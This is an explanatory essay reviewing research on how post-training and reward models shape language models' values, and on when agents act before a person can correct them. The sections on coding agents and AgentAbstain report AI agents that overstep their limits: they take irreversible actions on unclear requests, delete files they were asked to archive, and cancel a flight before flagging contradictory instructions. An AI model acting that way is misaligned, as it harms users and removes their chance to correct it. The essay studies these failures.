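Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) found in *Value Drifts* that the preferred and rejected answers in two popular preference datasets usually took similar positions on subjects such as immigration and differed mainly in style. Training language models on these datasets hardly changed the models' positions. Most of the change had come earlier, from training on example answers. One set of examples raised the share of neutral answers a Llama model gave on immigration by 38 percentage points, while another raised the share of supportive answers by 15 points.

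The researchers then wrote 9,453 pairs in which one answer supported a position and the other opposed it. They trained on these pairs with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which adjusts a language model to fit comparisons without a separate reward model. When the preferred answers supported immigration, the Llama model's probability of supporting it rose by 53 percentage points. When the preferred answers opposed immigration, the model moved only part of the way towards opposing it, because it had rarely taken that position before.

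Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) measured how much opposing data it takes to remove a preference in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* They trained versions of Llama 3.1 8B on different mixtures of Democratic and Republican answers to survey questions, then trained each version again. With training on example answers, a second mixture between 40 and 60 per cent Democratic was enough to balance every version. With DPO, an even mixture left the versions close to where they had started, and those with extreme preferences needed a clear majority of answers from the other side to become balanced.

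Whether DPO's result is a fault depends on what the model is supposed to learn. If it is supposed to learn which of two views one person holds, equal evidence for both should leave the prior odds unchanged. If it is supposed to learn what share of people hold each view, an even split should pull the estimate towards one half.

Models that began neutral, or whose initial preference was reversed by later training, also changed their answers more often under interventions such as an instruction to take the other side. Both studies trained language models rather than reward models, so their figures can't be combined with the 100,000 comparisons for Llama and Gemma.

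### Honesty and kindness

Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models*, found a similar early change and lasting difference in a richer task. A speaker has tasted someone's cake and privately rated it from one to five stars. The language model chooses what the speaker would say from eight phrases, such as "not amazing". The researchers describe the choice with a formula that psychologists had developed for people:

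P(phrase) ∝ exp(α(ω₁ × information + ω₂ × kindness + ω₃ × presentation))

Information is how well the listener could work out the true rating, and kindness is how good a rating they would infer. Presentation is how well the phrase conveys the balance between honesty and kindness that the speaker wants to project. The researchers infer the weights from the model's choices, as in inverse reinforcement learning.

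Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B were each trained on two collections of comparisons with two algorithms, for eight combinations in total. The largest changes came in the first quarter of training. Throughout training, Qwen put more weight on information than Llama did, and less on presentation. A collection that emphasised harmlessness raised the weight on kindness in both models, but didn't make their weights converge.

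The one exception was the balance that the speaker wanted to project, which ended up similar in all four runs that used proximal policy optimisation (PPO). PPO trains a language model to get high scores from a reward model, and all four runs used the same reward model, which may explain the similarity. Both language models had started as finished assistants, so their differences may come from the developers' earlier post-training. Christian and colleagues' results from base models are therefore stronger evidence that pretraining is a source of such differences.

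### Benchmark scores and base models

A reward model with a high benchmark score can still have inherited social biases. Ghazaryan and Dönmez (2026), in *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased*, compared benchmark scores with social biases in 24 models, including language models trained with DPO. Higher scores correlated with better recognition of safe and moral answers (rank correlation 0.80) and with avoiding stereotypes about race (0.56) and religion (0.52). The correlation with avoiding gender stereotypes was −0.37, which could be due to chance. Of the 16 dedicated reward models in their wider test, 12 significantly favoured sentences containing gender stereotypes, and none favoured the alternatives.

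The correlations for race and religion disappeared when Ghazaryan and Dönmez compared only models with the same kind of base model. The base model's family predicted stereotype avoidance better than the benchmark score did. Related reward models often share preference data as well, so this doesn't show that pretraining caused the difference.

Sometimes the later training matters more than the base model. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested how often reward models favour a wrong answer suggested by the user, on questions the models can otherwise get right. Of two reward models from the same training pipeline, the one built on Llama did so 31 per cent of the time and the one built on Qwen 24 per cent. Another developer's reward model, also built on Llama 3.1 8B, did so 58 per cent of the time.

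### Are the differences cultural?

In 2025, Christian and colleagues described the Llama-based reward model's highest-scoring words as more "individualistic" and the Gemma-based model's as more "interdependent". People often use similar terms to contrast cultures, including in the comparisons of models with national surveys. But Llama and Gemma both come from American companies, and all the prompts were in English.

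Qwen's stronger lean towards communion fits the familiar idea that Chinese culture is more communal, but one Chinese model is too few to test it. The highest-scoring words also offer little support. After training on Skywork, the Qwen-based model's top five included "Create", "Learning" and most of the word "merchantability", which is common in software licences. Agency and communion also vary within a society. For example, psychologists have found that recommendation letters describe women in more communal terms than they do men.

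Different training texts could still have produced the split. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) describes pretraining data as a culturally skewed mixture, partly because sites such as Reddit have unrepresentative users. Researchers would need to know what each model was trained on to trace the difference to particular texts, and *What Carries Forward?* (2026) points out that developers can release a model's weights without its training data. *Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026) compared models that differed in the last part of pretraining. That part affected how the models learned to refuse requests, but the direction of apparent differences in their values depended on the scoring method.

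The 2026 study also doesn't show whether Llama or Gemma is closer to what people value, because it compares models only with one another. In 2025 the researchers did compare reward models with people, using data from a website where 12,515 volunteers had chosen between pairs of things with Wikipedia pages. The volunteers ranked "Universe" first, while five of the ten reward models ranked "Unconditional love" first. Rank correlations averaged 0.55 between reward models and 0.29 between reward models and volunteers. The volunteers weren't a representative sample, so these results don't show which reward model is better. But when two reward models trained on the same comparisons predict opposite choices, at least one is wrong about the people who made those comparisons.

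### From scores to conduct

A language model trained with a reward model can inherit the same bias twice, from its own pretraining and from the reward model. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a language model gives 60 to 40 odds to advice that favours independence over family. If the reward model started from the same language model and kept the whole bias, the training formula with β = 1 multiplies these odds of 1.5 by another 1.5. The probability of the independent advice rises from 60 to 69 per cent, although no rater expressed a view on it.

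The penalty for moving away from the starting model limits the effect of the reward but leaves the language model's own bias in place. In Bhatia and colleagues' tests, PPO hardly changed models' positions on immigration, even with comparisons written to change them. The reward model might therefore do little to add or remove bias in such training.

Reward models affect a system's output more directly when it generates many answers and picks the one with the highest score. Fein and colleagues tested this with 64 answers per question. When they reduced the influence of length on the scores of five reward models, the average accuracy of the chosen answers to mathematics questions rose from 62.1 to 62.8 per cent. This is direct evidence that a reward model's bias can affect which answer a system gives, though the effect here was small.

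Neither Christian and colleagues nor Ghazaryan and Dönmez trained an assistant with each reward model to see whether the assistants behaved differently. One-word answers may also be a poor guide to behaviour, because *LLMs Contain Multitudes* found that the setting in which people use a model changes its expressed values far more than rewording a question does.

A reward model's inherited lean towards agency or communion could matter when someone asks an assistant to plan a free weekend without stating a preference. If a solo course and a visit to relatives would otherwise score about equally, the choice of base model could decide between them, and it would push the plans of all such users in the same direction. The lean probably makes no difference to how a robot opens a pair of scissors.

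## Acting on the guess before the person can correct it

A prior matters most for early, irreversible acts, because the agent has little evidence when it acts and later evidence comes too late. Someone who dislikes an assistant's weekend plan can ask for another, but can't recover papers the assistant has put out with the rubbish. *Designing for Doubt* (2026) adds that in a task with many steps, an early irreversible act also limits which corrections remain possible.

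### When acting beats asking

Suppose that throwing the papers away is worth +1 to the desk's owner if they want it and −20 if they don't. Doing nothing is worth 0. Asking costs 0.5 for the interruption and reveals the truth, so the robot then throws the papers away only if the owner wants that. If p is the probability that they do, the expected values are

throw: p − 20(1 − p) = 21p − 20

ask: p − 0.5

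The robot should do nothing when p is below 0.5 and ask when p is between 0.5 and 0.975. If p is above 0.975, it should throw the papers away without asking.

| Probability that the owner wants the papers thrown away | Throw | Ask | Do nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | −7.40 | 0.10 | 0 |
| 0.95 | −0.05 | 0.45 | 0 |
| 0.98 | 0.58 | 0.48 | 0 |

The benefit of a correct act cancels out of the comparison between throwing and asking. If a wrong act costs L and a question costs c, acting beats asking only when

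1 − p < c / L

For the desk, c / L is 0.5/20, or 0.025. If the robot put the papers in a box instead, and the owner could get them back with a loss of only 2, the threshold would fall from 0.975 to 0.75. Irreversible acts therefore require much more accurate probabilities.

Suppose a robot assigns a probability of 0.98 to an owner wanting their papers thrown away, when only 80 in 100 such owners do. It expects to gain 0.58 by throwing them away, but on average it loses 3.2. Asking would gain 0.3. The robot is right about the most probable wish but too confident in it.

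Much smaller errors also matter. The robot in *EarlyCommit* was right 92 to 95 per cent of the time in cases where its average confidence was 0.98. With the desk's payoffs, this overconfidence would turn the expected gain of 0.58 into an average loss of 0.05 to 0.68.

Even a very confident prior can weaken quickly if the robot waits. Suppose the prior assigns a probability of 0.98 to the owner wanting the papers thrown away, 0.01 to wanting them filed and 0.01 to wanting them left alone. If the owner puts one paper back before the robot acts, the probability of throwing them away falls to about 0.84 and the robot asks the owner. The owner can't provide this evidence if the robot acts first.

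Checking that a robot's confidence is good enough takes many test cases. Even if the robot made no mistakes in testing, a company would need 119 cases to be 95 per cent confident that the robot's error rate was below one in forty. Those cases would also have to resemble the ones the robot will later act in.

### Whom a robot helps first

Language models' survey answers often differ from those of people in a given country. In *Auditing LLM-Governed Social Robots with Culture-Specific Moral Gradients*, Ng and Kasneci (2026) looked for similar mismatches in models' decisions by having them play a robot that must choose whom to help first. The nine scenarios, set in care, education and public services, required choosing between many people and few, young and old, or higher and lower status. For example, a hotel robot had to evacuate either three wheelchair users or one first, and a therapy robot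 had to give a session to either a chief executive or a homeless patient.

The audit tested GPT-4o, DeepSeek R1, Mistral Large and Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, all now old. They answered in English for the United States, Chinese for China, Japanese for Japan and Spanish for Mexico. With four kinds of prompt and 100 answers to each version, the audit covers 57,600 choices.

Ng and Kasneci compared these choices with the Moral Machine, an online experiment in which about 2.3 million people decided whom a driverless car should spare. In all four countries, people tended to spare larger groups, the young and those of higher status, but the strength of these preferences differed. Of the 117 countries ranked, Japan had the weakest preference for sparing more people.

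For each pair of countries, the researchers checked whether a model chose an option more often in the country with the stronger preference for it. A score of 1 means the model always got the order right, and −1 means it always reversed the order. The overall score was 0.086. Mistral Large scored 0.315, and the other three models scored between −0.051 and 0.069.

Telling the models which country they were in left the average score at 0.051. Also asking them to reason step by step lowered it to −0.079. Only a prompt that also described the country's tendencies helped much, raising the score to 0.319, but that prompt included part of the answer.

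A low score doesn't necessarily mean the robot would help the wrong person. Suppose 60 per cent of people in one country and 80 per cent in another want a robot to help the larger group first. If the robot knows nothing else, it should help the larger group every time in both countries. This policy would score 0, because the robot's choices don't differ between the countries. Ng and Kasneci write that ignoring cultural differences is not the same as choosing wrongly.

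Their claim that the models did better in Western languages is also weak. They report good calibration in about 31 per cent of cases for the United States and Mexico, but only 17 to 19 per cent for China and Japan. These figures exclude cases where a model got the order of the countries right but chose the generally preferred option less than half the time. Such cases were most common for China and Japan, where the preferences are weaker. Including them raises the figures to 39 per cent for the United States, 40 for Mexico, 37 for China and 44 for Japan.

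The disagreement between models is more convincing because it doesn't depend on the Moral Machine. In the American status scenarios, DeepSeek R1 chose the higher-status person about 3 per cent of the time and Gemini about 90 per cent. GPT-4o was inconsistent across scenarios. In 9 of 16 combinations of country and prompt, it always chose the homeless patient over the chief executive, but in 14 of 16 it always chose a celebrity over an ordinary traveller for ticket rebooking. Who gets help first could therefore depend on which model a hospital or station buys.

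So models fail to adjust to a country when choosing actions, as they do in surveys. The audit doesn't establish that their choices lean towards Western preferences. It also used written scenarios, so no robot acted on the choices.

### Early assumptions in conversation

A bad early guess would do less harm if models revised it properly. Under Bayes' rule, five facts lead to the same posterior whether they arrive in one message or five. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban, Hayashi and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models perform equally well in both cases.

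The researchers took 600 complete instructions for six kinds of task, such as writing code or solving arithmetic problems, and split each into pieces. A language model played the user and revealed at most one piece per message. In one arithmetic problem, the user first asked how long it would be before Jay was ready for a snowball fight, then said in later messages how many snowballs he wanted, how fast he made them and how fast they melted. For comparison, the researchers also gave the assistant all the pieces at once as a list.

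The 15 models kept 95.1 per cent of their performance on the original instructions when they got the pieces as a list, but performance fell by 39 per cent on average when the pieces came one at a time. It fell even though the longer conversations gave models several chances to answer on most tasks, since a conversation ended as soon as an answer was correct.

When Laban and colleagues split instructions across several messages, the models' best attempts were only 16 per cent worse, but the gap between the best and worst attempts at the same instruction more than doubled, to about 50 points. The models offered complete answers too early, filled in missing details with assumptions, and then relied too much on those answers. Splitting an instruction into just two messages was enough to cause the problem.

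Repeating what the user has said only partly helps. On four of the tasks, GPT-4o averaged 59.1 when it received the instruction in pieces, one at a time, 76.6 when a final message repeated all the pieces, and 93.0 when it received the original instruction. Its earlier answers may still have influenced the last one.

Newer models have improved a little. According to The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy*, Laban's team found that recent models lost an average of 33 per cent of their accuracy, though some lost only 10 to 20 per cent on Python programming.

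*Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (2026) objects that the simulated users never corrected a wrong assumption, and that a tentative early answer is not necessarily a mistake. The objection is fair for a chatbot, because a real user who sees a wrong answer will often say so. It is weaker for an agent working out of the user's sight.

Training can reduce the problem. *Found in Conversation* (2026) largely closed the gap by training models on the answers they gave when instructions were complete. *Mitigating Lost in Multi-turn Conversation via Curriculum RL* (Li et al., 2026) also rewarded models for holding back when they lacked information, which raised the rate at which they did so appropriately from 33.5 to 73.4 per cent. In tests of systems that look up documents, *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026) found at least one model that kept nearly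 all its accuracy over several messages. For an agent, learning to hold back matters more than learning to give a better final answer, because a better answer doesn't undo what the agent has already done.

### Agents that act on unclear requests

In *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested agents that maintain software systems. They wrote 32 versions of each of 69 tasks, such as deleting old copies of code. The versions differed in how clearly they stated the action and its target, and in how much damage a mistake could do. The agents could act without asking for confirmation.

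Agents should act less often when a mistake would do more harm, because the threshold for acting is higher. These agents acted in 65.5 per cent of runs when the damage would be contained, and in 64.0 per cent when it would be irreversible and spread to shared systems.

The agents were also too willing to guess the target. When the instruction named it exactly, 67.9 per cent of the runs in which they acted were correct and stayed within bounds. With the vaguest instructions, they still acted in 59.5 per cent of runs. Only 8.6 per cent of those runs were correct and stayed within bounds, and 75.1 per cent affected something the user had not meant. How often the agents asked a question depended heavily on the model. Claude Haiku 4.5 asked in 38 to 45 per cent of runs, and DeepSeek V4 in 1.7 per cent.

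*AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) similarly found that models were no more likely to hold back when their actions had consequences. It gave 17 models 263 pairs of tasks that were identical except that one version contained a reason not to go ahead, such as contradictory instructions. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, handled both versions correctly in 59.5 per cent of pairs. On average, models correctly held back in 58.5 per cent of tasks that would change something and in 61.8 per cent of tasks that only required a report. In one case, seven models cancelled a flight before pointing out that the instructions for rebooking contradicted each other.

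Similar mistakes happen outside tests. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of agents mishandling files. In 76 of them the model pursued the wrong goal, sometimes deleting files that the user had asked it to archive, much as the desk robot throws away papers that the owner wants filed. But a collection of reports can't show how often such mistakes happen.

Asking prevents them only if people pay attention to the question. Ji and colleagues cite a figure from Anthropic that users of its coding agent, Claude Code, approve 93 per cent of permission requests. Many of those requests probably deserve approval, but people may also approve out of habit. Suppose the desk's owner notices a wrong proposal only half the time, and p is 0.8. Asking is then worth

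0.8 − 0.2 × 0.5 × 20 − 0.5 = −1.7

so the robot should leave the papers alone.

None of these studies elicited a model's prior over what the user wanted and traced an irreversible act back to it. The agents may have been too confident in their guess about the user's goal, or they may have been unsure and ignored the risk. The itch-scratching robot that pressed too hard on a patient's arm is closer to such evidence, because a language model wrote its reward. But a search guided by a task score selected that reward, so the robot's action doesn't show how likely the model thought patients were to want that much force.

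Researchers could test the connection by recording the probabilities a model assigns to the user's possible goals just before each action, then finding out what the user wanted. This would show whether to correct the prior or the rule for acting on it.

### Treating a written reward as evidence

An agent can also be cautious about the reward function itself. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, treat a written reward as evidence about what its designer wants. They assume that the designer chose it because it leads to good behaviour in the situations they had in mind, M. If r is the true reward and r̃ the written one, the likelihood is

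P(r̃ | r, M) ∝ exp(β × V)

where V is the true reward that a robot would earn in M by pursuing r̃, and β expresses how well the designer chooses. Bayes' rule then gives a posterior over true rewards.

In the main example, a designer writes a reward for a robot that crosses grass and dirt to reach a target, and doesn't think of lava. The true reward might treat lava as harmless or as disastrous. In a world without lava, the written reward would work equally well in either case, so it gives no evidence about which is right. A robot that plans for the worst plausible reward will go around the lava.

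The same reasoning applies to a passport on the desk if the designer considered only scrap paper. The written reward doesn't cover passports, so the robot's decision depends on its prior. A language model could help a great deal here because its training text contains plenty about the value of passports, but the model's overconfidence would also fully affect the decision.

The method protects the passport only if some hypothesis in the set values passports differently from scrap paper. If the robot represents both as loose paper, every hypothesis gives them the same value and the robot has no reason for caution. Planning for the worst case also makes a robot avoid unfamiliar things that are harmless or useful.

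Using the method on rewards that a language model has written would also be a problem, because the likelihood assumes that a written reward works in the situations its author considered. In Wang and colleagues' tests, several programs failed in the environments the model had written them for.

### Training an assistant to expect uncertainty

*AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) trained an assistant directly on an assistance game. A person and the assistant build a house in a simplified version of Minecraft, a game about placing and breaking blocks, with more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. A neural network predicts which block belongs in each place and what the person will do next, and a search program uses these predictions to choose the assistant's moves.

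With a simulated player, the assistant built about 26 per cent of the house and reduced the player's actions from 245 to 179. An assistant trained to imitate an expert helper built 3 per cent. Real players rated the new assistant's helpfulness 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for the imitator and 4.0 for a human expert. The new assistant also learned from corrections. In one game it built the walls too high, and when the player broke one of the extra blocks, it removed the others.

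In Minecraft, though, a right block earns one point and a wrong one loses one point, so placing a block is worthwhile on average if its chance of being right is above 0.5, far below the desk's threshold of 0.975. Either player can also easily break a wrong block later, so the experiment doesn't show how the assistant would behave if its first mistake were permanent.

Laidlaw and colleagues propose training language models in a similar way. Messages would be the moves, and the goals would come from a large curated dataset of tasks people might want done. One language model would play the person, and another would judge whether the conversation had completed the task. Because the reward would depend on the whole conversation, the assistant would have an incentive to ask questions before answering.

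The mix of tasks in the dataset would act as the assistant's prior. If the dataset lacked a kind of task, the assistant would get no practice at recognising it and might mistake it for a more familiar one. It might still handle some missing tasks. The Minecraft assistant helped with houses it had not seen, although they came from the same collection as the training houses. If developers had a language model write the task descriptions, the model's assumptions about what people want would also become part of the prior.

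The simulated person also has to behave like a real one. In Minecraft, simulated players trained only to build well predicted real players' moves poorly. Models trained on just 18 recorded sessions with five people predicted those moves much better.

### One move to correct a robot

Lazarski and Fisac also derive a general limit on how much a robot can learn from one move when it expects the person to act like a near-perfect solo builder. If a move is among the k best for the right goal and the m best for a wrong one, it can multiply the odds in favour of the right goal by at most m/k, which is 2 in the block game. If the robot instead expects informative moves and the person makes them perfectly, one move identifies the right shape, provided the robot's prior gives that shape a nonzero probability.

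Real people make mistakes, so the prior matters again, and an overconfident one can still prevent the correction from working. The person's reliability is β, as in the earlier likelihoods. If the robot starts with a probability of 0.3 for the right shape, the formulas imply that, with the setting used in the paper's charts, the informative move brings this probability to one half when β is about 1. Someone with that reliability picks the better of two moves, one point apart in value, 73 per cent of the time. If the robot starts at 0.01, β must be about 270 to reach one half, which means a person who practically never makes a mistake.

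The guarantee also requires every goal to have a move that signals only that goal and doesn't slow the task. The set therefore can't contain more goals than the person has moves available at that moment, so a language model that adds goals makes this condition harder to meet. Lazarski and Fisac provide a procedure for checking whether a given set meets it.

The procedure can't detect that the person's goal is missing from the set. If a robot uses the designer's list for the desk and expects deliberate signals, it could take a returned paper as a clear request to file it, even though the owner wants the papers left where they are.
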